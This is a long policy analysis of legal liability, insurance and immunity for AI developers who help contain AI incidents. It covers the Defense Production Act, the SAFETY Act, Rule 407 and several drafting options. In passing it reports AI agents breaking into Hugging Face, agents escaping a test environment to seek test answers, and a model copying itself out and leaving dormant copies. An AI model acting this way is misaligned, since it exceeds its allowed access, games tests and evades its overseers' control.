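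Trout examined which AI companies could survive a $20 billion bill, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could. Smaller start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not, and for OpenAI and Anthropic it depended on whether investors would put in more money after a disaster. He used figures from 2025, and the leading start-ups have grown quickly since. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) finds that inability to pay is a particularly serious problem among companies that sell legal advice from AI, many of which are young and have little money. A small business that uses someone else's model may therefore be less able to pay damages than the developer that built it.

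A nearly bankrupt firm also has some reason to spend more on safety, because its victims would otherwise collect that money, which in effect makes safety cheaper for the firm. But according to research that Trout reviews, this matters little when the chance of disaster is low. Trout also cites studies of environmental damage that found strong evidence that firms behave worse when they cannot pay for the harm they cause, and that compulsory insurance can help.

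Insurance has its own moral hazard, because the insurer pays for the policyholder's carelessness. Insurance improves safety only if the insurer checks what the firm does and charges accordingly. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, doubt that insurers could do this for most AI risks. Cyber insurers mostly relied on questionnaires and set premiums by a company's revenue or industry, so better security earned little or no discount. They also lacked data on which precautions worked, partly because lawyers were wary of putting findings in writing.

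Insurers may not offer much cover anyway. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites a report that state regulators approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies.

Trout, who works for a company that insures AI risks, proposes requiring developers to carry insurance, but only against catastrophes and preferably from a single insurer that they own together. Such an insurer would have the money and the motive to study rare disasters. Each developer's premium would need to reflect its precautions, because otherwise the premium would act as a tax and leave the developer's incentives unchanged.

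In *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) suggests a different remedy. When a developer causes a small incident that could easily have been a catastrophe, courts could award punitive damages that reflect the larger danger. The developer would then pay something for risks whose full damages it could never afford. As Weil acknowledges, this works only if smaller incidents tend to come before catastrophes. It also conflicts with the approach that worked in aviation, where regulators waived penalties so that pilots would report close calls. A developer that expected a huge award over a minor break-in would have a strong reason not to report it.

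### Reputation and competition

In the model, lawsuits are the developer's only reason to be careful. Customers also punish unsafe products, and Trout argues that this works best for frequent mistakes that affect buyers. A developer whose coding tool keeps deleting files will lose business even if nobody can sue. Customers have much less reason to care about harm to strangers. In December 2025, seven months before the Hugging Face intrusion, Trout gave the example of an AI model that copies itself out of a test and commits cybercrimes before anyone catches it. Liability matters most for incidents like this, so a shield for the original harm would weaken the developer's reason to be careful most in these cases.

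A bad enough incident could hurt every AI developer by damaging the industry's reputation. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, American nuclear operators realised that the public judged them as a group, and they created an institute to inspect one another's plants. A shared reputation gives uninvolved AI developers a financial reason to help contain an incident, but it also gives each developer less reason to prevent one, because its rivals bear part of the damage.

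The race between developers may also affect safety spending more than any lawsuit would. Trout suspects that the heads of OpenAI and xAI wouldn't behave much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash to cover an accident. If he is right, the harm from a liability shield and the benefit of more liability would both be smaller than the model predicts. But this is a thought experiment, and those executives might answer differently after a year of state investigations.

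*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a single developer that supplies an AI model to several competing businesses. The developer's safety training makes the AI model more valuable to all of them, but the developer has to bargain over its fee and captures only part of the gain, so it may spend too little on safety. The competing businesses tend to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit. An extension that makes the developer liable for accidents gives similar results, which suggests that liability may matter less when developers and their customers can adjust their prices to share its cost. Tsoy's analysis deliberately leaves out catastrophes, and it does not cover outsiders such as Hugging Face, which had no contract through which OpenAI could have shared the cost of the intrusion.

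### Regulation and conditional protection

Protecting a developer from lawsuits reduces safety less if regulators already require the right precautions, but regulators often do not know which precautions are right. Liability fails when victims do not sue or firms cannot pay. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983) compares these weaknesses and finds that either system can work better, but that using both is generally best.

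The fines in current AI law are too small to replace lawsuits. According to Schwarcz and Wolff, California's frontier AI law caps the penalty at $1 million, even if an incident leads to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. The $10 million safety measure would reduce a developer's expected fine by $10,000. Schwarcz and Wolff still prefer the law's emphasis on reporting, because regulators and insurers would learn from the reports which dangers are real and which safeguards work.

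A safe harbour tries to combine the two systems. If a developer could gain full immunity by taking the $10 million measure, it would spend the $10 million to avoid an expected bill of $40 million. But it would then have no financial reason to take any precaution that the law did not list. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) warns against granting blanket immunity in exchange for a certificate. The danger is greatest when the technology changes faster than the list, and in AI a list could be out of date within months.

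Scholars disagree about how much AI governance should rely on liability. Weil wants it to be central, though he accepts that it does little to fund safety research that everyone can copy, and that strict rules could push developers abroad. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts that injured people need the courts but argues that lawsuits have serious weaknesses as a way to govern how companies develop frontier models, where judges and juries would end up defining reasonable care. Ryan Calo, the law professor quoted by Axios, thinks negligence law can push AI companies towards better testing and controls, as he says it has in computer security. Schwarcz and Wolff draw nearly the opposite lesson from computer security, where they found that insurers helped companies limit their liability without making them much safer.

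People disagree partly because they have different lawsuits in mind. If an AI agent wipes a hospital's records, the hospital can identify what it lost and who was responsible. Someone harmed by a gradual change, such as a rise in misinformation, would struggle to identify either.

### Evidence from medical implants

The closest real test of a shield for uninvolved firms comes from medical implants. In the 1980s Vitek, an American company, made a popular jaw implant that contained about five cents' worth of material from DuPont, the chemical company. The implants began to break apart inside patients, and Vitek filed for bankruptcy in 1990. Patients and their spouses then filed 651 lawsuits against DuPont, which had far more money. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but the litigation took ten years and cost it more than $40 million, although it had earned only a few thousand dollars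 from the implants.

*When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) reports that DuPont and other large suppliers then stopped selling materials to makers of permanent implants. In a survey from the period, about 60% of suppliers said they were unwilling to supply implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits. Many of the rest demanded that buyers indemnify them and prove they could afford to.

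The researchers compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices. They left out jaw and breast implants because those had safety problems of their own. After 1990, implant patents fell by 36% relative to the others. American firms cut back more than foreign ones, which could buy from suppliers outside the United States. This makes it more likely that the shortage of materials, rather than a loss of interest in implants, caused the fall. DuPont and the other suppliers did not reduce their own research, because implants were a tiny part of their business.

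The Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998 protects companies that supply materials for implants if they take no part in designing, testing or making the implants and the material itself is not defective. A supplier can ask a court to dismiss a claim early, before legal costs mount. Implant patents recovered four to five years after the Act passed. Galasso and Luo call this pattern "only suggestive", because implant makers had also found other materials and offered suppliers better indemnities.

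DuPont's position resembles that of a developer uninvolved in the incident. It had little to gain from supplying materials for implants and much to lose, and the prospect of winning in court did not keep it in the market. The act left implant makers liable, so they kept their main reason to make implants safe. But suppliers had years to decide whether to leave, while an AI developer may have to decide overnight whether to help. The study also counted new inventions, so it cannot show whether suppliers became less careful once the law protected them.

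In a later study, *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo (2024) followed 45 large device makers from 1995 to 2020. While a firm was defending a major group of lawsuits, which typically took about seven years, it introduced about 40% fewer new products of the type in dispute. Its other products were unaffected, and the decline ended soon after the litigation did. Products released after a lawsuit had fewer and less severe reported problems than earlier ones, and the firms seemed to put more of their research into safety.

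This supports the model's prediction that firms invest more in safety when they have to pay for harm. The support is weaker than it may appear, because people sue over products that have gone badly wrong, and the next ones would probably have been safer on average even without a lawsuit. Older research is mixed. In the studies Galasso and Luo review, firms with higher liability costs spent more on research, and states that reduced doctors' liability had fewer new medical devices. Trout cites other studies in which more liability made little or no difference to product safety.

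The 2024 study also found that publishing reports of problems with medical devices significantly affected how likely a firm was to be sued. It compared public reports with reports on about 100 types of device that the Food and Drug Administration had kept in a non-public database for two decades. If AI incidents follow the same pattern, developers that disclose more will expect to pay for a larger share of the harm they cause. This will give them more reason to prevent incidents, but also to hide those that still happen.

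## How a law protecting those who contain AI incidents could be drafted

The economic case is strongest for a law that protects uninvolved developers from lawsuits over their help but leaves every developer liable for incidents its own systems cause. To write one, legislators would have to decide when protection starts, which acts it covers and who compensates people who can no longer sue. They could also choose a weaker measure than immunity or leave the law unchanged.

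### Leaving the law as it is

Negligence law already allows for emergencies. A court asks what a reasonably careful developer would have done with the same information and as little time. An engineer who cuts off the wrong customer while rogue agents are spreading may not have been negligent. On this view, immunity mainly helps developers that were careless even after allowing for the emergency.

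The allowance generally does not help a defendant whose own carelessness created the emergency, which excludes many developers responsible for an incident. Judges and juries apply it after the event, so a lawyer cannot promise during an incident that it will work. It also does not cover claims for breach of contract, breach of privacy or unauthorised access to computers.

No AI developer is known to have refused to help because it feared a lawsuit. While legislators wait for better evidence, developers and likely victims could sign their own agreements. For example, a hospital group and a developer could agree in advance who may ask for help, which systems the developer may enter, and who pays if the help goes wrong. A patient or a neighbouring clinic could still sue the developer, but the hospital group could promise to cover the developer's costs.

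### Government indemnity and orders

The government could make a similar promise, but it would have to be explicit. The makers of Agent Orange, a herbicide the American military used in Vietnam, spent heavily defending and settling injury claims, then asked the government to repay them. According to Fed Circuit Blog's *Hercules, Inc. v. United States*, they argued that their contracts implied a promise to cover such costs, or that the government had guaranteed its own specifications. The Supreme Court (1996) ruled against them, six to two.

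Injured people cannot simply sue the government instead, because the law that allows injury suits against the United States does not make it liable for its contractors' wrongs (Congressional Research Service, 2007). Public Law 85-804 already allows some agencies to indemnify contractors in certain circumstances. Those agencies could sign standby contracts with AI developers before an incident, if the work fell within that statute.

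The Defense Production Act of 1950 offers a different kind of protection. It lets the president require companies to put orders that serve national defence ahead of other work. Under the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense*, nobody is liable for damages or penalties for an act or omission that results "directly or indirectly" from complying with an order under the act, even if a court later finds the order invalid. That would reassure a developer ordered to supply a model to responders. An order to switch a model off would fit the act less easily, because the act mainly concerns supply.

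It is unclear which lawsuits this provision blocks. The Department of Justice argued in its Agent Orange brief that the provision covers only claims by customers whose orders the government's work has displaced or delayed, though the text contains no such limit. On the department's reading, a bank that lost access to a model because responders needed the computing power could not sue, but a hospital whose files the model deleted could. When the meat company Tyson relied on the act during the covid pandemic, a federal court rejected its argument without deciding whether the act could apply to injury claims, according to Cecire, Peters and Hart in *New COVID-19 Defense Production Act (DPA) Actions*.

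President Trump invoked section 707 again on 18 February 2026. His order, *Promoting the National Defense by Ensuring an Adequate Supply of Elemental Phosphorus*, gives American producers of glyphosate weedkillers "all immunity provided for in section 707". Drugwatch's *Will Trump's Glyphosate Order Shield Roundup* (2026) concluded that only the courts could settle whether this blocks lawsuits over Roundup, a glyphosate weedkiller. A president could try the same approach, without asking Congress, for an AI developer, even one whose own product had caused the harm.

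The power to issue orders may also become harder to use quickly. A bill described in the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* would allow priority orders only after an official had declared a national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. A House committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April.

### The SAFETY Act's cap on liability

After the attacks of September 2001, Congress passed the *Support Anti-terrorism by Fostering Effective Technologies Act of 2002*, or SAFETY Act, to encourage companies to sell anti-terrorism technology. A company applies to the Department of Homeland Security for approval and buys as much liability insurance as the department requires. If terrorists attack and people sue over the technology, the company owes no more than that insurance covers. Plaintiffs cannot win punitive damages, and only those with physical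 injuries can claim for pain and suffering.

Approval typically lasts five years, according to the Department of Homeland Security's *Benefits To Your Company*. A company can also apply for certification. A certified company is presumed to have a complete defence unless a plaintiff shows fraud or wilful misconduct in what the company told the department.

One criterion for approval is whether the company would probably withhold the technology without protection. It is sensible to ask AI developers the same question, which most older liability shields never required anyone to answer. The insurance requirement also guarantees victims some money.

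The SAFETY Act would rarely apply to an AI incident. It covers unlawful acts that use methods "designed or intended to cause mass destruction, injury or other loss", which does not describe AI agents that escape a test environment to look for the test's answers. Congress could write a version for AI, but DHS would have to review models that developers replace every few months. It is also unclear how courts would treat the act's cap on liability. Inside Government Contracts' *OSAI Issues Guidance on the Government Contractor Defense for Certified Anti-Terror Technologies* (2015) noted that nobody had tested the act's protections in court in the 13 years since it passed.

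### Later repairs as evidence

A developer may worry that shutting a model down will look like an admission that it should have done so earlier. Under *Rule 407* of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a plaintiff cannot use a safety measure taken after an injury to prove negligence or a defective product, if the measure would have made that injury less likely. The drafting committee quoted a Victorian judge who rejected the idea that because "the world gets wiser as it gets older", it must have been foolish before, but its main reason for the rule was to avoid discouraging people from making things safer.

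Plaintiffs can still use the measure for other purposes. If a developer claims it had no way to stop its agents, plaintiffs can show that it stopped them the next day.

The rule suits a single accident better than an incident that spreads, because it excludes only evidence of measures taken after the plaintiff's own injury. If a developer blocks its agents from one hospital's network on Monday and they break into another hospital on Wednesday, the first hospital cannot use Monday's block to prove negligence, but the second can. The rule also would not stop Hugging Face from telling a court that OpenAI took a compromised server offline six days before the break-in. A legislature could close this gap by extending the rule to every containment measure in the same incident.

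Courts also disagree about how closely the measure must relate to the injury. *Limiting Limited Liability* (McQuillan, 2023) contrasts two medical product cases. One appeals court excluded a new warning label without asking why the company had changed it, while a trial judge in Ohio required a causal connection between the injury and the later measure. The first court's broader reading would protect a developer that overhauled all its safeguards after an incident.

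Neither reading of the rule would give much protection to a developer that investigates itself. *"Remedial Measures" Defined*, a section of a legal reference work, says that the rule generally does not cover reviews or studies after an accident. States have their own versions of the rule. Under the Texas Rules of Evidence's *Rule 407*, a manufacturer's written warning to a buyer about a defect can help prove the defect.

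### Clearance under competition law

The antitrust exemption in the 2015 cyber law probably does not let rivals agree to hold back dangerous models. The Defense Production Act offers a way to permit such agreements. If the president finds a possible direct threat to national defence, companies can make voluntary agreements with the president's approval. Companies that follow these agreements have a defence against antitrust suits. The Congressional Research Service warns that this defence probably does not cover claims under state consumer protection laws.

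Developers would need to negotiate an agreement before an incident. It could set out which models they would pause and for how long. Officials could attend the negotiations to make sure that developers did not discuss prices. Customers would lose some antitrust claims, but people injured by a developer's carelessness could still sue.

### When protection should begin and end

If Congress wanted to go further and grant immunity, it could make protection depend on an official declaration, as the PREP Act does. Everyone would then know when protection began and what it covered. But HHS took up to 12 days to file its declaration after the cruise-ship passengers flew home in May 2026, while OpenAI's agents were inside Hugging Face for only three days. A declaration could cover help already given, but a developer deciding whether to help could not be sure that one would be issued.

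A request for help from the victim or a government agency is quicker and leaves a record. The victim can also give permission to enter its systems. Relying on a request does not work if the victim has not noticed the attack, or if a developer needs to shut down its own model.

Letting developers rely on their own judgement is the fastest option and the easiest to abuse. A company could withdraw an unprofitable product and claim to be containing an incident. The law could require a reasonable belief that serious harm was imminent, but courts would then have to decide much the same question as in a negligence case.

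It would make sense for the conditions for protection to depend on what the developer does. Developers could use their own judgement on their own systems, but need a request before working on someone else's and an official order for anything that would disrupt many bystanders. Gruetzemacher draws a similar distinction between automatic circuit-breakers, which are politically easy to install now, and escalating measures that need official authorisation. Nobody makes a decision when a circuit-breaker trips, so a court would have to consider whether the developer had set it sensibly beforehand.

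Ortega's proposal focuses on systems that developers have released to the public, so a law based on it would need a broader definition of an incident to cover internal models such as those that attacked Hugging Face.

Protection also has to end, but Gruetzemacher warns that an incident that seems to be over may start again, because a hostile system could leave dormant copies of itself behind. The law could therefore give 72 hours of automatic protection and let an official extend it.

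### Who and what the law should cover

Protecting only AI developers would keep the law narrow and easy to supervise, but it would leave out companies that may be just as important. A cloud provider can cut off an agent's computing power, and a victim such as Hugging Face holds evidence that others need. A law that protected anyone doing containment work would cover them.

The hardest choice is whether to exclude the developer responsible for the incident from protection, as the Clean Water Act excludes the company responsible for an oil spill. Excluding the developer preserves its incentive to prevent incidents, and it usually has a duty to act anyway. But it may be the only company able to switch the model off, so its hesitation could do the most damage. A compromise would excuse it from contractual penalties for a brief emergency shutdown while leaving it liable for injuries, property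 damage and the original incident.

The law could list the protected acts, such as withdrawing a model, revoking keys, sharing logs and lending a model to responders. An engineer could check a list quickly, but drafters can easily overlook something, as they did when the PREP Act left out certain masks. A general phrase such as "reasonable steps to contain an incident" would cover more acts but cause more arguments in court. A law with both a list and a general phrase would give certainty for the common acts and some protection for the rest.

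Legislators would also have to say whether immunity covers delays in containment. A developer that waits 20 minutes so that an ambulance service can switch to a backup has made a decision about containment, but one that leaves an alert unread should not be immune, because it has made no such decision.

### Carelessness and compensation

If wilful misconduct is the only exception, helpers can be very sure they are protected, but the law also protects those who are grossly negligent. An exception for gross negligence requires basic care but leads to more lawsuits about what that means. Legislators could reduce the uncertainty by naming a few minimum steps, such as confirming who asked for help and checking whether emergency services use an account before closing it.

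Drafters could also still allow all claims for death and personal injury, as the Clean Water Act does. That protects the people with the most to lose. But a developer asked to help a hospital may worry most about harm to patients, so it would probably want an indemnity for those claims.

If immunity prevents injured people from suing a developer that helped, they bear their own losses unless the law makes someone else pay. Charging the developer responsible for the incident is fairer and preserves its incentive to be careful, provided that it can be identified and has the money. Taxpayers can always pay, but they would then be covering the cost of a private company's carelessness. An industry fund would spread the cost among developers, but careful ones would subsidise the others unless contributions reflected each company's precautions. The best arrangement is probably to charge the responsible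 developer first and use an industry fund for whatever it cannot pay.

### Reporting, evidence and a sunset clause

Congress could protect only developers that report an incident within 24 hours, California's deadline for the most urgent incidents. However, if developers lost their immunity for reporting an hour late, cautious lawyers might advise them not to rely on the law. A fine that grew with each day of delay would be more proportionate.

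Containment can destroy evidence, since deleting a rogue agent may delete the record of what it did. The law could require a developer to first copy the logs and the version of the model involved, unless this would let the incident spread. The duty should start as soon as staff suspect an incident, because officials may not ask for records until later. The attorneys general did not tell OpenAI to preserve its records until two weeks after the company discovered its role in the break-in.

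A sunset clause would force Congress to check whether the law had made anyone act faster. It could also leave companies unsure whether the law's protections will last, as the short extensions of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 have done.

The Defense Production Act avoids part of this problem. Most of the act expires unless Congress renews it, but its protection for companies that comply with orders does not expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). An AI law could similarly stop protecting new acts after, say, five years but permanently protect developers for help they gave before then.

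### Three scenarios

The choices lead to different results in three invented cases:

- During an attack by another company's agents, an uninvolved developer lends responders a model, which deletes a hospital's files.
- A responsible developer shuts down its model, and its business customers lose income.
- A responsible developer gives investigators logs showing that its staff ignored warnings before its agents broke into a hospital.

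Assume that the losses are financial and that any carelessness during containment falls short of gross negligence. The table shows who would pay.

| Option | Lent model deletes files | Shutdown costs customers income | Logs show ignored warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new law | The lender if it was negligent, and possibly the responsible developer | The developer, unless its contracts excuse emergency shutdowns | The developer, if the hospital proves its claim |
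| Immunity for anyone who contains an incident | The hospital, unless it can recover from the responsible developer | The customers | The developer |
| Immunity for uninvolved helpers only, with the responsible developer paying | The responsible developer | As under existing law | The developer |
| Government indemnity for containment | The government | The government, if it agrees to cover responsible developers | The developer |
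| Defense Production Act order | The hospital or the lender, depending on how courts read the act | Probably the customers, if the order required the shutdown | The developer |
| Cap like the SAFETY Act's | The lender's insurer up to the cap, then the hospital | As under existing law, because a shutdown is not an approved product | The developer |

Suppose the deleted files cost the hospital $40 million and the lender had to carry $25 million of insurance. A liability cap at that amount would leave the hospital with $15 million in losses from help it may not have asked for. Making the responsible developer pay would avoid that loss and still protect the lender, so it is the best option here if the developer has the money.

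Whether to protect a developer from claims over a shutdown is harder to decide. The customers did nothing wrong, but a developer that expects large claims from them has a reason to keep a dangerous model running. The law could divide the cost between them by excusing the developer from contractual penalties for the first few days while requiring it to refund customers for the lost service. If a patient died because an ambulance service lost access to the model, the family should still be able to sue.

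The logs affect whether the hospital can prove its case. They hardly change who ought to pay, because the hospital is suing over the break-in and none of these options protects the developer from that claim. If the law kept both the copy sent to investigators and the developer's original records out of court, the hospital might have to bear the loss itself. If it excluded only the copy, the hospital could demand the originals, and the developer would gain little. Regulators could instead reduce their own penalties for a developer that hands over its logs promptly. The developer would still have to pay the hospital, which would give it a reason to hide or destroy the logs, so the penalty for doing that would need to be serious.

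### When nobody knows whose system is responsible

If responsibility is determined in hindsight, as under the Clean Water Act, a developer that suspects its own model caused the incident has a reason not to help contain it.

Congress could instead protect a developer as a helper until it knows, or should have realised, that its own system was involved. To prevent wilful ignorance, the developer would have to search its records promptly and share what it found. Suppose OpenAI had lent Hugging Face a model on 17 July, before it knew that its own agents were responsible for the break-in, and the model had damaged some files on the 18th. OpenAI would be immune from lawsuits over the damaged files but not over the break-in. Hugging Face could still dispute that immunity by arguing that a proper search on the 17th would have revealed the agents' involvement, since OpenAI found the stolen credentials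 among their files two days later.

This protection would conflict with a rule that makes the responsible developer pay for every helper's mistakes. OpenAI would be immune as a helper but liable for the same damage as the responsible developer. To avoid this, the industry fund would have to cover any damage a developer caused by helping while it was honestly unsure whether it was responsible for the incident. This would only slightly weaken the developer's incentive to prevent incidents, as long as it still paid for the incident itself and for other helpers' mistakes.

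The fund could also pay victims during the investigation and later recover the money from whoever was responsible, as the 1976 swine flu law let the government recover money from careless vaccine makers. If several developers' models had contributed, the developers could argue over their shares of the cost without delaying payment to victims. If nobody found the source, the fund would bear the loss, so developers that had nothing to do with the incident would pay for it.
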